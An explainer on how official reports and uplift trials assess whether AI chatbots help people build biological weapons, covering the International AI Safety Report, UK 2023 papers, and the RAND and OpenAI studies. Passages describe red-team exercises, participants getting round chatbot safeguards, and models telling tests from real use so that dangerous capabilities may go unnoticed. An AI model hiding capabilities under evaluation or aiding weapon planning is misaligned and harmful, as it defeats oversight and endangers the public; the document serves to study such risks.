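# How the International AI Safety Report and government assessments describe the evidence on AI and biological weapons

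## What is biological uplift, and who writes the official reports on it?

Biological uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a biological task, beyond what they could do with the resources they already have. Governments worry about uplift in making weapons from pathogens or toxins. A chatbot that helps a student through a laboratory protocol could in principle also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and since 2023 a series of official reports has assessed how much it would help. The central one is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific literature that the UK government commissioned in November 2023 and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

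The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots. Biological AI tools, which developers train on biological data to predict or design proteins, for instance, are a borderline case. The current edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts some of them as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many uses. One example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of many kinds of biological molecule. The edition's statements about "general-purpose AI" may therefore cover more than chatbots.

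### Uplift and marginal risk

As a harmless example with invented numbers, suppose 100 students with no laboratory training each try to grow baker's yeast on a plate so that the colonies stand apart from one another. Half may search the web, and the other half may also ask a chatbot. With search alone, 20 of the 50 students succeed; with search and the chatbot, 25 of the 50 do. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates, 10 percentage points. The chatbot group's 50% success rate overstates the chatbot's contribution, since about four in five of those successes would probably have happened without it.

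An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with a control group who do not. Bengio and colleagues call this an uplift study, and give internet access without AI as an example of the baseline.

Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to harm. It is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. Its size depends on which tools count as existing, and the glossary by Bengio and colleagues includes earlier AI models along with other technologies. Suppose that four successive chatbots each add 3 percentage points to the students' success rate. Each release adds only 3 points over its predecessor, but a student with the newest chatbot is 12 points better off than a student with web search alone. Both figures are correct, so readers have to check which baseline a writer is using for "marginal risk".

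The same glossary defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so uplift alone doesn't determine risk. An analyst also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials, how likely the police would be to catch them, and how bad the result would be. Risk also depends on who receives the help, because a small uplift to a determined and well-equipped group could add much more risk than a large uplift to people who would never attempt an attack. Most studies separate novices, often people with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant field, from experts, often people with a doctorate, though researchers draw the line in different places.

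### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers cannot directly test whether chatbots increase the number of biological attacks, because that would require giving chatbots to would-be attackers and counting the attacks. They use indirect measures instead, some of which resemble real misuse more closely than others.

Knowledge tests are the furthest from real-world use. A model answers questions about biology, and the testers compare its score with that of human specialists. The tests cost little, and a developer can repeat them on every new model, but they don't involve a human user. A model may answer every question about growing yeast correctly while a student using it keeps contaminating the plates. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They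 write that such results often seem to overstate a system's practical value. Tests can also understate risk, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and a dangerous capability might therefore go unnoticed.

Expert ratings of written plans come somewhat nearer to measuring uplift, because an attacker would need a plan. Specialists rate the accuracy and completeness of a plan written by a model, or by a person with the model's help. But they judge only the text, and a plan that reads well to someone with twenty years of laboratory experience may be useless to the person who has to follow it. Unless the specialists also rate plans written without AI, the ratings describe what the model can do but don't measure uplift.

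An uplift trial on paper compares people who have the AI system with people who don't. Both groups work on the same questions or the same plan, and graders mark the results, ideally without knowing who had the system. Such trials involve no laboratory work, and they are often small, which makes a real difference harder to detect. In the yeast example, the students with the chatbot did 10 points better, but with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to about 29 points better. Statisticians would call that a null result, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant, though there may still be a real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points, the researchers would need nearly 400 students in each group.

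In a wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work instead of writing about it. Researchers accept the expense because of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into written instructions. Someone working with yeast, for example, might learn how lightly to draw the loop across the plate, or what a healthy colony looks like on the second day. Protocols omit such details mostly because the people who write them no longer notice what they do by habit. One of the main disputes about uplift is whether AI can substitute for this kind of skill. A reason for doubt is that a model that learned from text learned from documents with the same omissions. However, a user can describe a failed attempt to a chatbot, or show it a photograph, and ask what went wrong, which nobody can do with a manual.

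Even a wet-lab study reproduces only part of what an attack would involve. For safety, researchers test harmless substitutes for the steps that concern them. They provide the lab, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find. The volunteers have a few weeks and no intent to cause harm, whereas a real group might have more time and motivation, or might never obtain a working incubator. These studies are also slow, and developers have usually replaced the model by the time the results appear.

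Cases in which someone is known to have used AI to try to make a biological weapon are the most direct evidence of misuse. They are also the weakest measure of uplift in one respect, because they have no control group. Even with the chat logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether the person would have got as far with a search engine. An absence of public cases also shows little, because it could mean that nobody has tried, that people tried and failed unnoticed, or that the authorities have kept an investigation secret.

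This ordering ranks directness and not quality. A large, careful trial on paper can teach more than a wet-lab study with a dozen participants.

### The documents

The main documents, in order of publication:

- October 2023: the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and expressly not a statement of policy. "Frontier AI" is the UK's term for the most capable general-purpose models.
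- May 2024: the Interim Report, with the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for the summit in Seoul.
- January 2025: the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for the summit in Paris.
- October 2025: the First Key Update, a short supplement on capabilities and their implications for risk, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* series.
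- November 2025: the Second Key Update, on risk management and technical safeguards.
- February 2026: the second full edition, for the summit in Delhi.

Public bodies in the UK and the United States have published their own assessments over the same years. A newer international synthesis, the Preliminary Report of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, came out on 1 July 2026. Bengio co-chaired the report, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded.

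### How the International AI Safety Report is made

According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an international and independent "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules, under which the writers synthesise scientific literature through an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". That exception has some importance in biology. A reader cannot assume that the writers have weighed intelligence assessments or unpublished company tests, because these are not scientific literature.

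The UK government described the principles as inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The resemblance is limited, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and no government has that power over the International AI Safety Report. The Chair, the lead writers and the writing group have full discretion over its content. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and they incorporate comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues describe the Expert Advisory Panel's contribution as technical feedback only.

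Governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) nominate the panel's members. The nominees include officials and academics, and Japan's nominee for the first edition came from Sony. The "over 100 experts" cited for the second edition include advisers and panel members; the writing team has a little over 30 people. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed that edition, and all five sell the systems the report assesses. Bengio's 2025 list of reviewers did not include OpenAI.

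The secretariat, which runs the process day to day, sits mainly in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Mila provides further staff. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that the UK has agreed to host the secretariat until it has a long-term international home, and that neither industry nor government influenced the content. However, UK AISI also tests AI models, so it supports a review of a field in which it produces evidence. This does not prove influence, but it is relevant when the report cites UK AISI's work.

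The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition states that it "does not represent" the views of the Chair, individual contributors or the governments that supported it, and the 2026 edition states that it "does not necessarily represent" them. The report's statements about biological weapons are therefore the judgement of an independent writing team under a Chair who takes ultimate responsibility for them. A government does not adopt those statements as its own position by nominating a panel member.

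The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The panel list of January 2025 includes Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The February 2026 list omits the United States but keeps the other 29 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on the Chair's site, also gives the number of nominating nations as 29. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only because it counts the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio confirmed to the press on publication that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. The American AI companies stayed on as reviewers.

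In the reference list of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated" sources, which they define as papers published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half their authors at one. This matters in biology because companies carry out much of the testing. System cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model before release, have the asterisk, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The asterisk does not mark studies that a company paid for but outsiders wrote, or studies with a minority of company authors. Some asterisks may also be missing. The reference for AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has none. An asterisk is therefore good evidence that a source comes from industry, but its absence is weaker evidence that a source is independent.

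### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues justify writing about risks on such uneven evidence by what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They therefore narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they consider scientific understanding most limited, and dropped subjects the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. For some of these frontier risks, they write, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

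The first edition fell behind developments in AI before it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication in January OpenAI released early results for a new model, o3, that beat earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a Chair's note, Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and said that no information yet existed to confirm or rule out major new risks. The Key Updates were a response to this problem, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover any studies from 2026.

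This describes the policymaker's position well, but it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to act, and whether acting too early or too late would be worse. People who mainly fear premature regulation can therefore accept it as easily as people who mainly fear an epidemic. Several AI companies had to settle these questions for themselves in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

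## What did the UK government's papers of 2023 say, and on what evidence?

In the autumn of 2023 the UK government had far less evidence than the AI companies had two years later. Between 25 October and 1 November it published four texts that touch on AI and biological weapons, with wording that ranges from "unclear" to "almost certainly". The main one is the discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, whose web edition is *Frontier AI* (2023). The second and third are its annexes, Annex A on possible futures and Annex B on security. The fourth summarises the roundtable discussions on the summit's first day.

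The subtitle of the UK government's discussion paper, "on the need for further research into AI risk", describes it fairly. The paper concentrates on evidence for risks and acknowledges that some experts think some of those risks are overstated. Eight outside experts, including Bengio, commented on the text, but the government notes that the paper does not represent their views.

### The passage on biology

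The UK government's *Frontier AI* covers biology in its discussion of misuse, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks". "Dual use" means that the same knowledge or tool can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The passage has sixteen footnotes in a few hundred words. Its opening paragraph contrasts AI's benefits for the life sciences with the risk that people misuse the same capabilities to develop weapons, and ends with the statement that experts disagree about how much risk AI advances will pose for biosecurity.

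In 2023, the UK government said that existing models can give users tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions, and may tell them how to acquire biological and chemical materials. It said the models also have some ability to design experiments and work out why one failed. These abilities don't establish uplift, because a model could have all of them and still help an attacker no more than a search engine would.

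The paper deals with uplift in a single sentence, which appears under "Projected capabilities" although it concerns the evidence at the time. It calls it unclear whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". This is the most exact description of the evidence in any of the four texts, but it has no footnote. The judgement just after it, that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security risks is "still limited", has no footnote either.

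Those two sentences are hard to reconcile. If no study had compared chatbots with web search, then no study had shown that the chatbots' contribution was limited. It could have been zero, or larger than expected. "Still limited" could also be defended on the grounds that an attack has many steps, and better information may change little if materials and laboratory skill remain hard to come by. The paper does add that significant barriers remain for "novel laboratory work". But "still limited" has no footnote, so the reader cannot tell whether it rests on this kind of reasoning or on a measurement.

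The passage had only two sources on what a chatbot does for a would-be attacker, and one of them was not yet public. That one was a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. Six of the sixteen footnotes (193, 194, 196, 203, 207 and 208) cite it, all marking it as "forthcoming", and five of them cite nothing else. The government relied on it for its claims about disagreement among experts, tailored instructions, help with experiments and the remaining barriers, and for the forecast of further progress. The other source, in footnote 195, is a study in which people without scientific training used chatbots. Most of the remaining footnotes cite technical papers on chemistry software and protein design, which document what researchers can do with these tools.

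### One hour with a chatbot

Footnote 195 cites only one study for the claim that "studies have shown" that AI systems may give instructions on acquiring materials. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called "Safeguarding the Future". Students who were not scientists had to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic.

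Within an hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens and given guidance on producing them, suppliers, and paying others to do the laboratory work. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as someone credibly identifies pandemic-class agents, language models will make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

A study like this can show that something is possible. This one showed that chatbots available in mid-2023 would quickly produce this kind of material for people with no scientific background. One successful attempt is enough to show that, even without a control group. The result is useful to a developer who believed that the model's safeguards would prevent such answers.

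The exercise cannot show uplift because Soice and colleagues describe no comparison with a group using only web search. In the yeast example from the previous section, this is like counting successes among the students with the chatbot without testing the students with web search alone. A second class with a search engine and the same hour might have found the same information, or much less, since people who don't know a field often don't know what to search for. The result is therefore compatible with a large uplift or none.

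Their conclusion also goes beyond access to information. An hour with a chatbot yields only text, which does not show whether an untrained person could act on it. The conclusion is also a forecast that depends on somebody first showing convincingly that a given pathogen could cause a pandemic.

The UK government used only the modest part of the study by Soice and colleagues. It wrote that systems "may provide instruction" but did not mention wide access to pandemic agents. Its caveat about web search applies directly to the study, but comes several paragraphs after the footnote and doesn't refer to it.

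### The NTI report, once published

The report that the government had cited six times came out in the week of the summit. NTI launched it as part of the "AI Fringe", a series of events alongside the official meeting, according to NTI's *Report Launch*. Readers of the discussion paper therefore had to wait about a week to check most of the paper's claims about biology.

For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a study of expert opinion, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, bioscience and related fields, and discussed the preliminary findings with them and others at an online workshop in August 2023. They ran no experiment and did not seek a consensus. They attribute views to "some", "many" or "nearly all" experts, mostly without numbers.

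The interviews are legitimate evidence, since people who have spent years in laboratories are well placed to judge how hard laboratory work is. They were less able to judge how much chatbots would help a beginner, because in August 2023 ChatGPT was less than a year old and nobody had much experience of it. But the discussion paper states flatly that models "can" do various things, and it cites the interviews for these claims in the same form of footnote it uses for technical experiments.

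The published text supports the government's claims, though usually with qualifications that the government left out. Carter and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, but describe the disagreement more precisely. Experts broadly agreed that AI tools were likely to pose some biosecurity risk, and nearly all of them raised the possibility that a malicious person could get information about pathogens or toxins from a chatbot. They disagreed about how useful that information would be. Some argued that chatbots add very little to what people have long been able to find through internet searches. Several others thought that a chatbot could quickly bring a newcomer to the level of understanding of an undergraduate, or even a doctoral student.

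Academics told the interviewers that the models' tailored instructions lacked precision or accuracy when they asked more technically sophisticated questions. Chatbots also stated falsehoods convincingly, and novices are the least able to notice them. Many experts mentioned the models' ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, but on the basis of published information, and a user would still need some practical skill to verify that an experiment had worked.

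The government's wording departs furthest from its source in describing the barriers. Carter and colleagues list funding, infrastructure, access to materials and tacit knowledge as obstacles for a person with little expertise in biology, including one seeking a well-known pathogen. The government's discussion paper refers to barriers to "novel laboratory work". If "novel" means never done before by anyone, the paper makes the obstacles look narrower than the experts described. The word may only mean new to the person attempting the work.

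The government's passage omits two disagreements from the interviews that matter for everything that came later. First, experts differed over how much tacit knowledge a chatbot can convey and how much an attacker needs. An attacker might avoid needing this knowledge by hiring a contract laboratory, though Carter and colleagues leave open how far a malicious customer would get. Second, the experts differed over who benefits. Novices have the most to learn from a chatbot but are in the worst position to use what they learn. People with some training in molecular biology could find the information without AI. But they may already have a laboratory and the experience to recognise a wrong answer, so saving them time could matter more than teaching novices, and an average effect across all users would hide this difference.

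The discussion paper also covers biological AI tools, even though the government had excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold from its definition of frontier AI. It includes them on the grounds that chatbots can make specialised tools easier to use. Carter and colleagues write that chatbots may increase the number of people able to cause harm, while biological design tools may increase the worst harm that anyone could cause. Specialists in protein design reported that 20 to 50 percent of designs met their criteria in the most successful tasks, and every candidate still needed laboratory testing. Carter and colleagues considered it very uncertain whether the tools would ever produce reliable designs for anything as complex as a pathogen.

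Little of this caution appeared in the publicity. One co-author's university, the University of Birmingham, announced the work under the headline *AI could be used to develop bioweapons if not regulated urgently*.

### What was "almost certain"?

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* has a different basis from the discussion paper: research, expert insight, open sources and intelligence assessments. It gives no references, so readers cannot trace its judgements to the evidence. It includes a probability yardstick, a scale that UK government analysts use to match ordinary words to ranges of probability. The examples below paraphrase judgements in Annex B.

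| Term | Probability | Example from Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI will continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated threat actors |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Political activists and lone actors will use generative AI for their own purposes |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some other technologies by 2025, possibly including biotechnology |
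| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

The scale measures how probable a statement is, not how large an effect will be. Even if analysts are almost certain that barriers will fall, the barriers may fall very little.

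The UK government made its judgement about barriers in a paragraph on threat actors in general. It wrote that generative AI will "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated actors who want to carry out attacks previously beyond them. The paragraph doesn't mention biology, and the judgement would be true even if generative AI only helped unskilled people run convincing frauds or write malicious code. The government expected digital risks, such as hacking and scams, to be the most likely and to have the highest impact up to 2025, so it probably had those mainly in mind.

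The discussion paper repeats the "almost certainly" judgement in its introduction to misuse, with a footnote to Annex B, but changes the wording. It replaces "generative AI", which in Annex B includes image generators and weaker open-source models, with "frontier AI", and omits the words about previously unattainable attacks. The sentence just before the judgement says that frontier AI may help bad actors to carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and "design biological or chemical weapons". Anyone who reads the two sentences together could conclude that the government was at least 95% sure that AI was making biological weapons easier to build, a judgement that does not appear in Annex B.

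Annex B covers biology in its own entry, under "Weapon instruction". It says that people can use generative AI to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that the safeguards of the leading companies vary in effectiveness. It expects other barriers to persist, such as the need for components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge. But it says these barriers have been falling and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend". The entry uses no terms from the yardstick, which does not include "could".

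One yardstick judgement covers biological weapons, at least by implication. In a paragraph on terrorism, Annex B says that anyone who uses generative AI for a sophisticated physical attack will still depend on physical supply chains, and that this will "almost certainly remain an impediment". Annex B treats biological weapons as a means of physical attack, so this is the closest any of the four texts comes to a quantified judgement about biological terrorism. The judgement is reassuring, but it does not specify how large the impediment is, and it runs only to 2025.

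The discussion paper does not repeat the reassuring judgement about supply chains. It says that current AI systems pose risks especially where biological and chemical supply chains already have vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since a supply chain can stop most people and still have gaps. But someone who read only the discussion paper would have learned about the gaps without learning that supply chains are an obstacle for most people.

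### A scenario and a summit summary

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) came from the UK Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The nearest item to biology in its list of risks is "reducing barriers to access harmful information". Bioweapons appear only in one of its five scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, developers release powerful open-source AI agents in the late 2020s without much safety infrastructure, and intelligence services start to learn of terrorist groups trying to use these agents to develop bioweapons.

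Annex A states that "scenarios are not predictions", and it deliberately leaves out largely benign futures. The scenario is a planning exercise and does not indicate how likely the government thought such an attempt would be. The government also warns in Annex A that the most extensive evaluations of models tend to come from the developers, with limited peer review.

The last of the four texts, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has the most direct statement about uplift. It collects summaries of the roundtables held on 1 November. The Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired the roundtable on misuse, which covered biosecurity. According to its summary, GPT-4 and equivalent systems make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks, including cyberattacks and "designing biological or chemical weapons". The summary cites no sources.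 The UK published it as Chair of the summit, not as government policy.

The summary's phrase "slightly easier" is a stronger claim than the one in the discussion paper a week earlier. It means that the systems add something to what an attacker could do without them, whereas the discussion paper had left open whether they add anything beyond web search. The summary gives no new finding that would explain the change. AI companies took part in the summit, and some participants may have known of unpublished tests, but nothing in the text indicates that they relied on any.

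The word "designing" is also hard to support. Most of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed thought the language models of the time were unlikely to come up with biological agents beyond the risks already established. They thought the models helped by finding and explaining published information. The sentence is easier to defend if the participants meant "planning", but readers can't tell whether they did. It also applies the same "slightly" to cyberattacks, although there was already some evidence that criminals were using AI for them.

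The four texts differ in confidence partly because they address different questions. Annex B considers whether AI would help unsophisticated attackers of any kind, and it could be nearly certain because helping one kind would be enough to make the claim true. The discussion paper's passage on biology addresses whether chatbots improve on web search for one kind of attack, without a study that could answer the question. Annex A describes what might happen by 2030 under chosen assumptions, which requires no estimate of probability.

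The papers also followed different rules. Annex B used a fixed vocabulary for probability, although not in every statement. The discussion paper cited published or forthcoming work for most of its claims, but gave no source for its most candid statement about the evidence. A roundtable summary has to be short and acceptable to its chair, and both worried and sceptical participants could accept the phrase "slightly easier". Testing whether the phrase was true of biology would have required comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only a search engine. Researchers published the first such trials within a few months of the summit.

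## Why did the interim report of May 2024 find no clear evidence of uplift?

In January 2024 two teams published uplift trials with an internet-only control group, and neither found a statistically significant difference. These trials supplied nearly all the direct evidence on uplift for the first version of the International AI Safety Report, published four months later. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states in its section on "dual use science risks" that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", and that future threats are "hard to assess and rule out". The few available studies gave no clear evidence that current systems could help malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does. Public research was also insufficient to tell whether near-term advances would change this.

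On its own, the phrase "no clear current threat" is more reassuring than the evidence allows, because the rest of the section describes how little was known. In his closing summary, Bengio wrote that it "remains unclear" how much current systems add to existing resources. The executive summary is more guarded. It lists biological attacks among the risks that could emerge as AI improves and notes that researchers debate their likelihood.

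The Interim Report does not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse, because of a lack of scientific work. It mentions software that can generate plausible new toxic molecules but draws no conclusion about chemical weapons. This is a gap in the assessment, not a low estimate of the risk. The UK government had gone further in October 2023, when it judged the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security risks to be "still limited".

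The interim report said there were few empirical studies of uplift in biology and that "current evidence is mixed". It cited a study by OpenAI (reference 166*, with an asterisk because it comes from industry) and the final report of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation (reference 411). The closing summary cites the OpenAI study again, but pairs it with RAND's preliminary report of 2023 (reference 429). According to the copy of RAND's abstract on Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the preliminary work found that AI could generate concerning text and left its operational impact to future research. It therefore doesn't support a statement about measured uplift, and 429 is probably a mistake for 411. Without it, the cited evidence comes from two trials, OpenAI's and RAND's.

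### RAND's red-team exercise

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker. They formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four fictional attackers to play, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each attacker, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM A), and a third had a different chatbot (LLM B). The study assigned the teams at random and gave each one seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. A typical team included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so the participants were not novices.

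Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the feasibility of each plan on a nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that is weak on one side scores lower this way than it would with an ordinary average. For example, a plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a viability score of 3 instead of 5.

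The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan came near the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7.

The exercise had so few teams that it could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of using a chatbot, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. For LLM A alone, it runs from about 1.8 points worse to 2 points better. Two points separate a plan with "significant flaws" from one with "several modest flaws".

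The chat logs suggest that the way the chatbots responded also contributed to the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. The exercise tested the chatbots with their safeguards on, so it didn't measure how much the same models would have helped someone who had removed those safeguards.

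Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with a chatbot. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of all 15 teams. They were the closest to novices in the exercise, but no similar team worked with the internet alone, so nobody knows whether the chatbots helped them. The third extra team was skilled at getting round safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. Judging by the chat logs and the team's own account, it scored well mainly because it read the academic literature carefully. The judges also didn't formally discuss its plan. Such discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar cut would have put this team behind one of the 12 regular teams.

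Mouton and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time could not help plan a biological attack. A null result from 12 teams is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. They offered other explanations themselves, including that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. A simpler explanation is that biological attacks are hard to plan with or without AI. In a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, they found 36 that used a biological weapon, or about 0.02% (misprinted in their report as 0.0001%).

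### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, who each worked alone in a session of up to five hours instead of over weeks. Half were experts with a doctorate and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

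The two main measures were accuracy (whether an answer included all the key steps) and completeness (whether it had the necessary detail). The table shows the results beside RAND's. The two studies' scales measure different things, so a point on one is not comparable to a point on the other.

| Trial and group | Measure | Difference from internet only | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, both chatbots | Viability, 1–9 | −0.22 | p = 0.64 |
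| LLM A | Viability, 1–9 | +0.12 | p = 0.87 |
| LLM B | Viability, 1–9 | −0.56 | p = 0.25 |
| OpenAI, experts | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.88 | Not significant after correction |
| Students | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.25 | Not significant after correction |
| Experts | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.82 | Not significant after correction |
| Students | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.41 | Not significant after correction |

GPT-4 did not save either group any time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It trusted the completeness scores less, because a chatbot writes long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may leave out details they found.

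The experts gained more than the students, although one might expect beginners to have more to learn. But the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, against about 1% of the experts'. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the experts gained more because of what they knew or because their model refused less. No students had the unrestricted model, so the trial didn't test the combination that worries people most, a beginner with a chatbot that will answer anything. The students weren't quite beginners either. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had intended.

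### Did the statistical correction hide an effect?

The experts' gain of 0.88 points led to a dispute, because its significance depended on how many comparisons the analysts counted. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and 50 independent tests have a 92% chance of giving at least one. OpenAI tested every measure for each task and group, so it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

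None of the differences passed the corrected threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. OpenAI didn't specify which difference it meant, and the sentence before the footnote gives both the experts' and the students' gains. It probably meant the experts' gain, which was more than three times as large.

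Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to press reports that GPT-4 posed at most a slight risk. He wrote that the research, "analyzed carefully, shows no such thing". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) reported that critics mainly objected to the correction, and that the results would have been significant without it. His claim about significance is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy, not completeness or the individual tasks.

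The critics have a good case. The Bonferroni correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes, but the obvious main question in this trial was whether people with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers. Accuracy rose on almost every task in both groups, and the correction does not take that consistency into account. It also makes a small trial much less likely to detect a real difference. With 25 people on each side, an uncorrected test of the kind OpenAI used has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between individual scores). At a threshold of 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

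However, OpenAI describes no main outcome chosen in advance. An analyst who chooses total accuracy after seeing the data may be choosing it because it showed an effect, which is what the correction guards against. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and require less evidence than the usual two-sided tests. A result that barely passes a one-sided test fails a two-sided one, and the footnote gives no p-value to show how far this result was from the threshold. If the correction hid an effect, the evidence for that effect was suggestive at best.

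Walsh also objected that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made a single early mistake could score much like someone who knew nothing. This scoring is realistic in that an early mistake would ruin a real attempt, but it loses information about what participants had learned. He also objected that OpenAI tested a single scenario, which seems mistaken, since OpenAI based each task on a different process and biological agent.

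OpenAI also had doubts about statistical significance. It wrote that conventional methods aim to avoid false positives, but that in a test for dangerous abilities a false negative may do much more harm. A false positive might delay a harmless model for a few months, while a false negative might put a dangerous one on the market. OpenAI also wrote that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Both doubts appear in footnote 4 of the Interim Report, where Bengio questions statistical significance as a measure of risk and notes how hard it is to set a danger threshold. The footnote cites no source and does not mention the dispute, so few readers would guess that its first point affects how to read one of the two trials behind the word "mixed".

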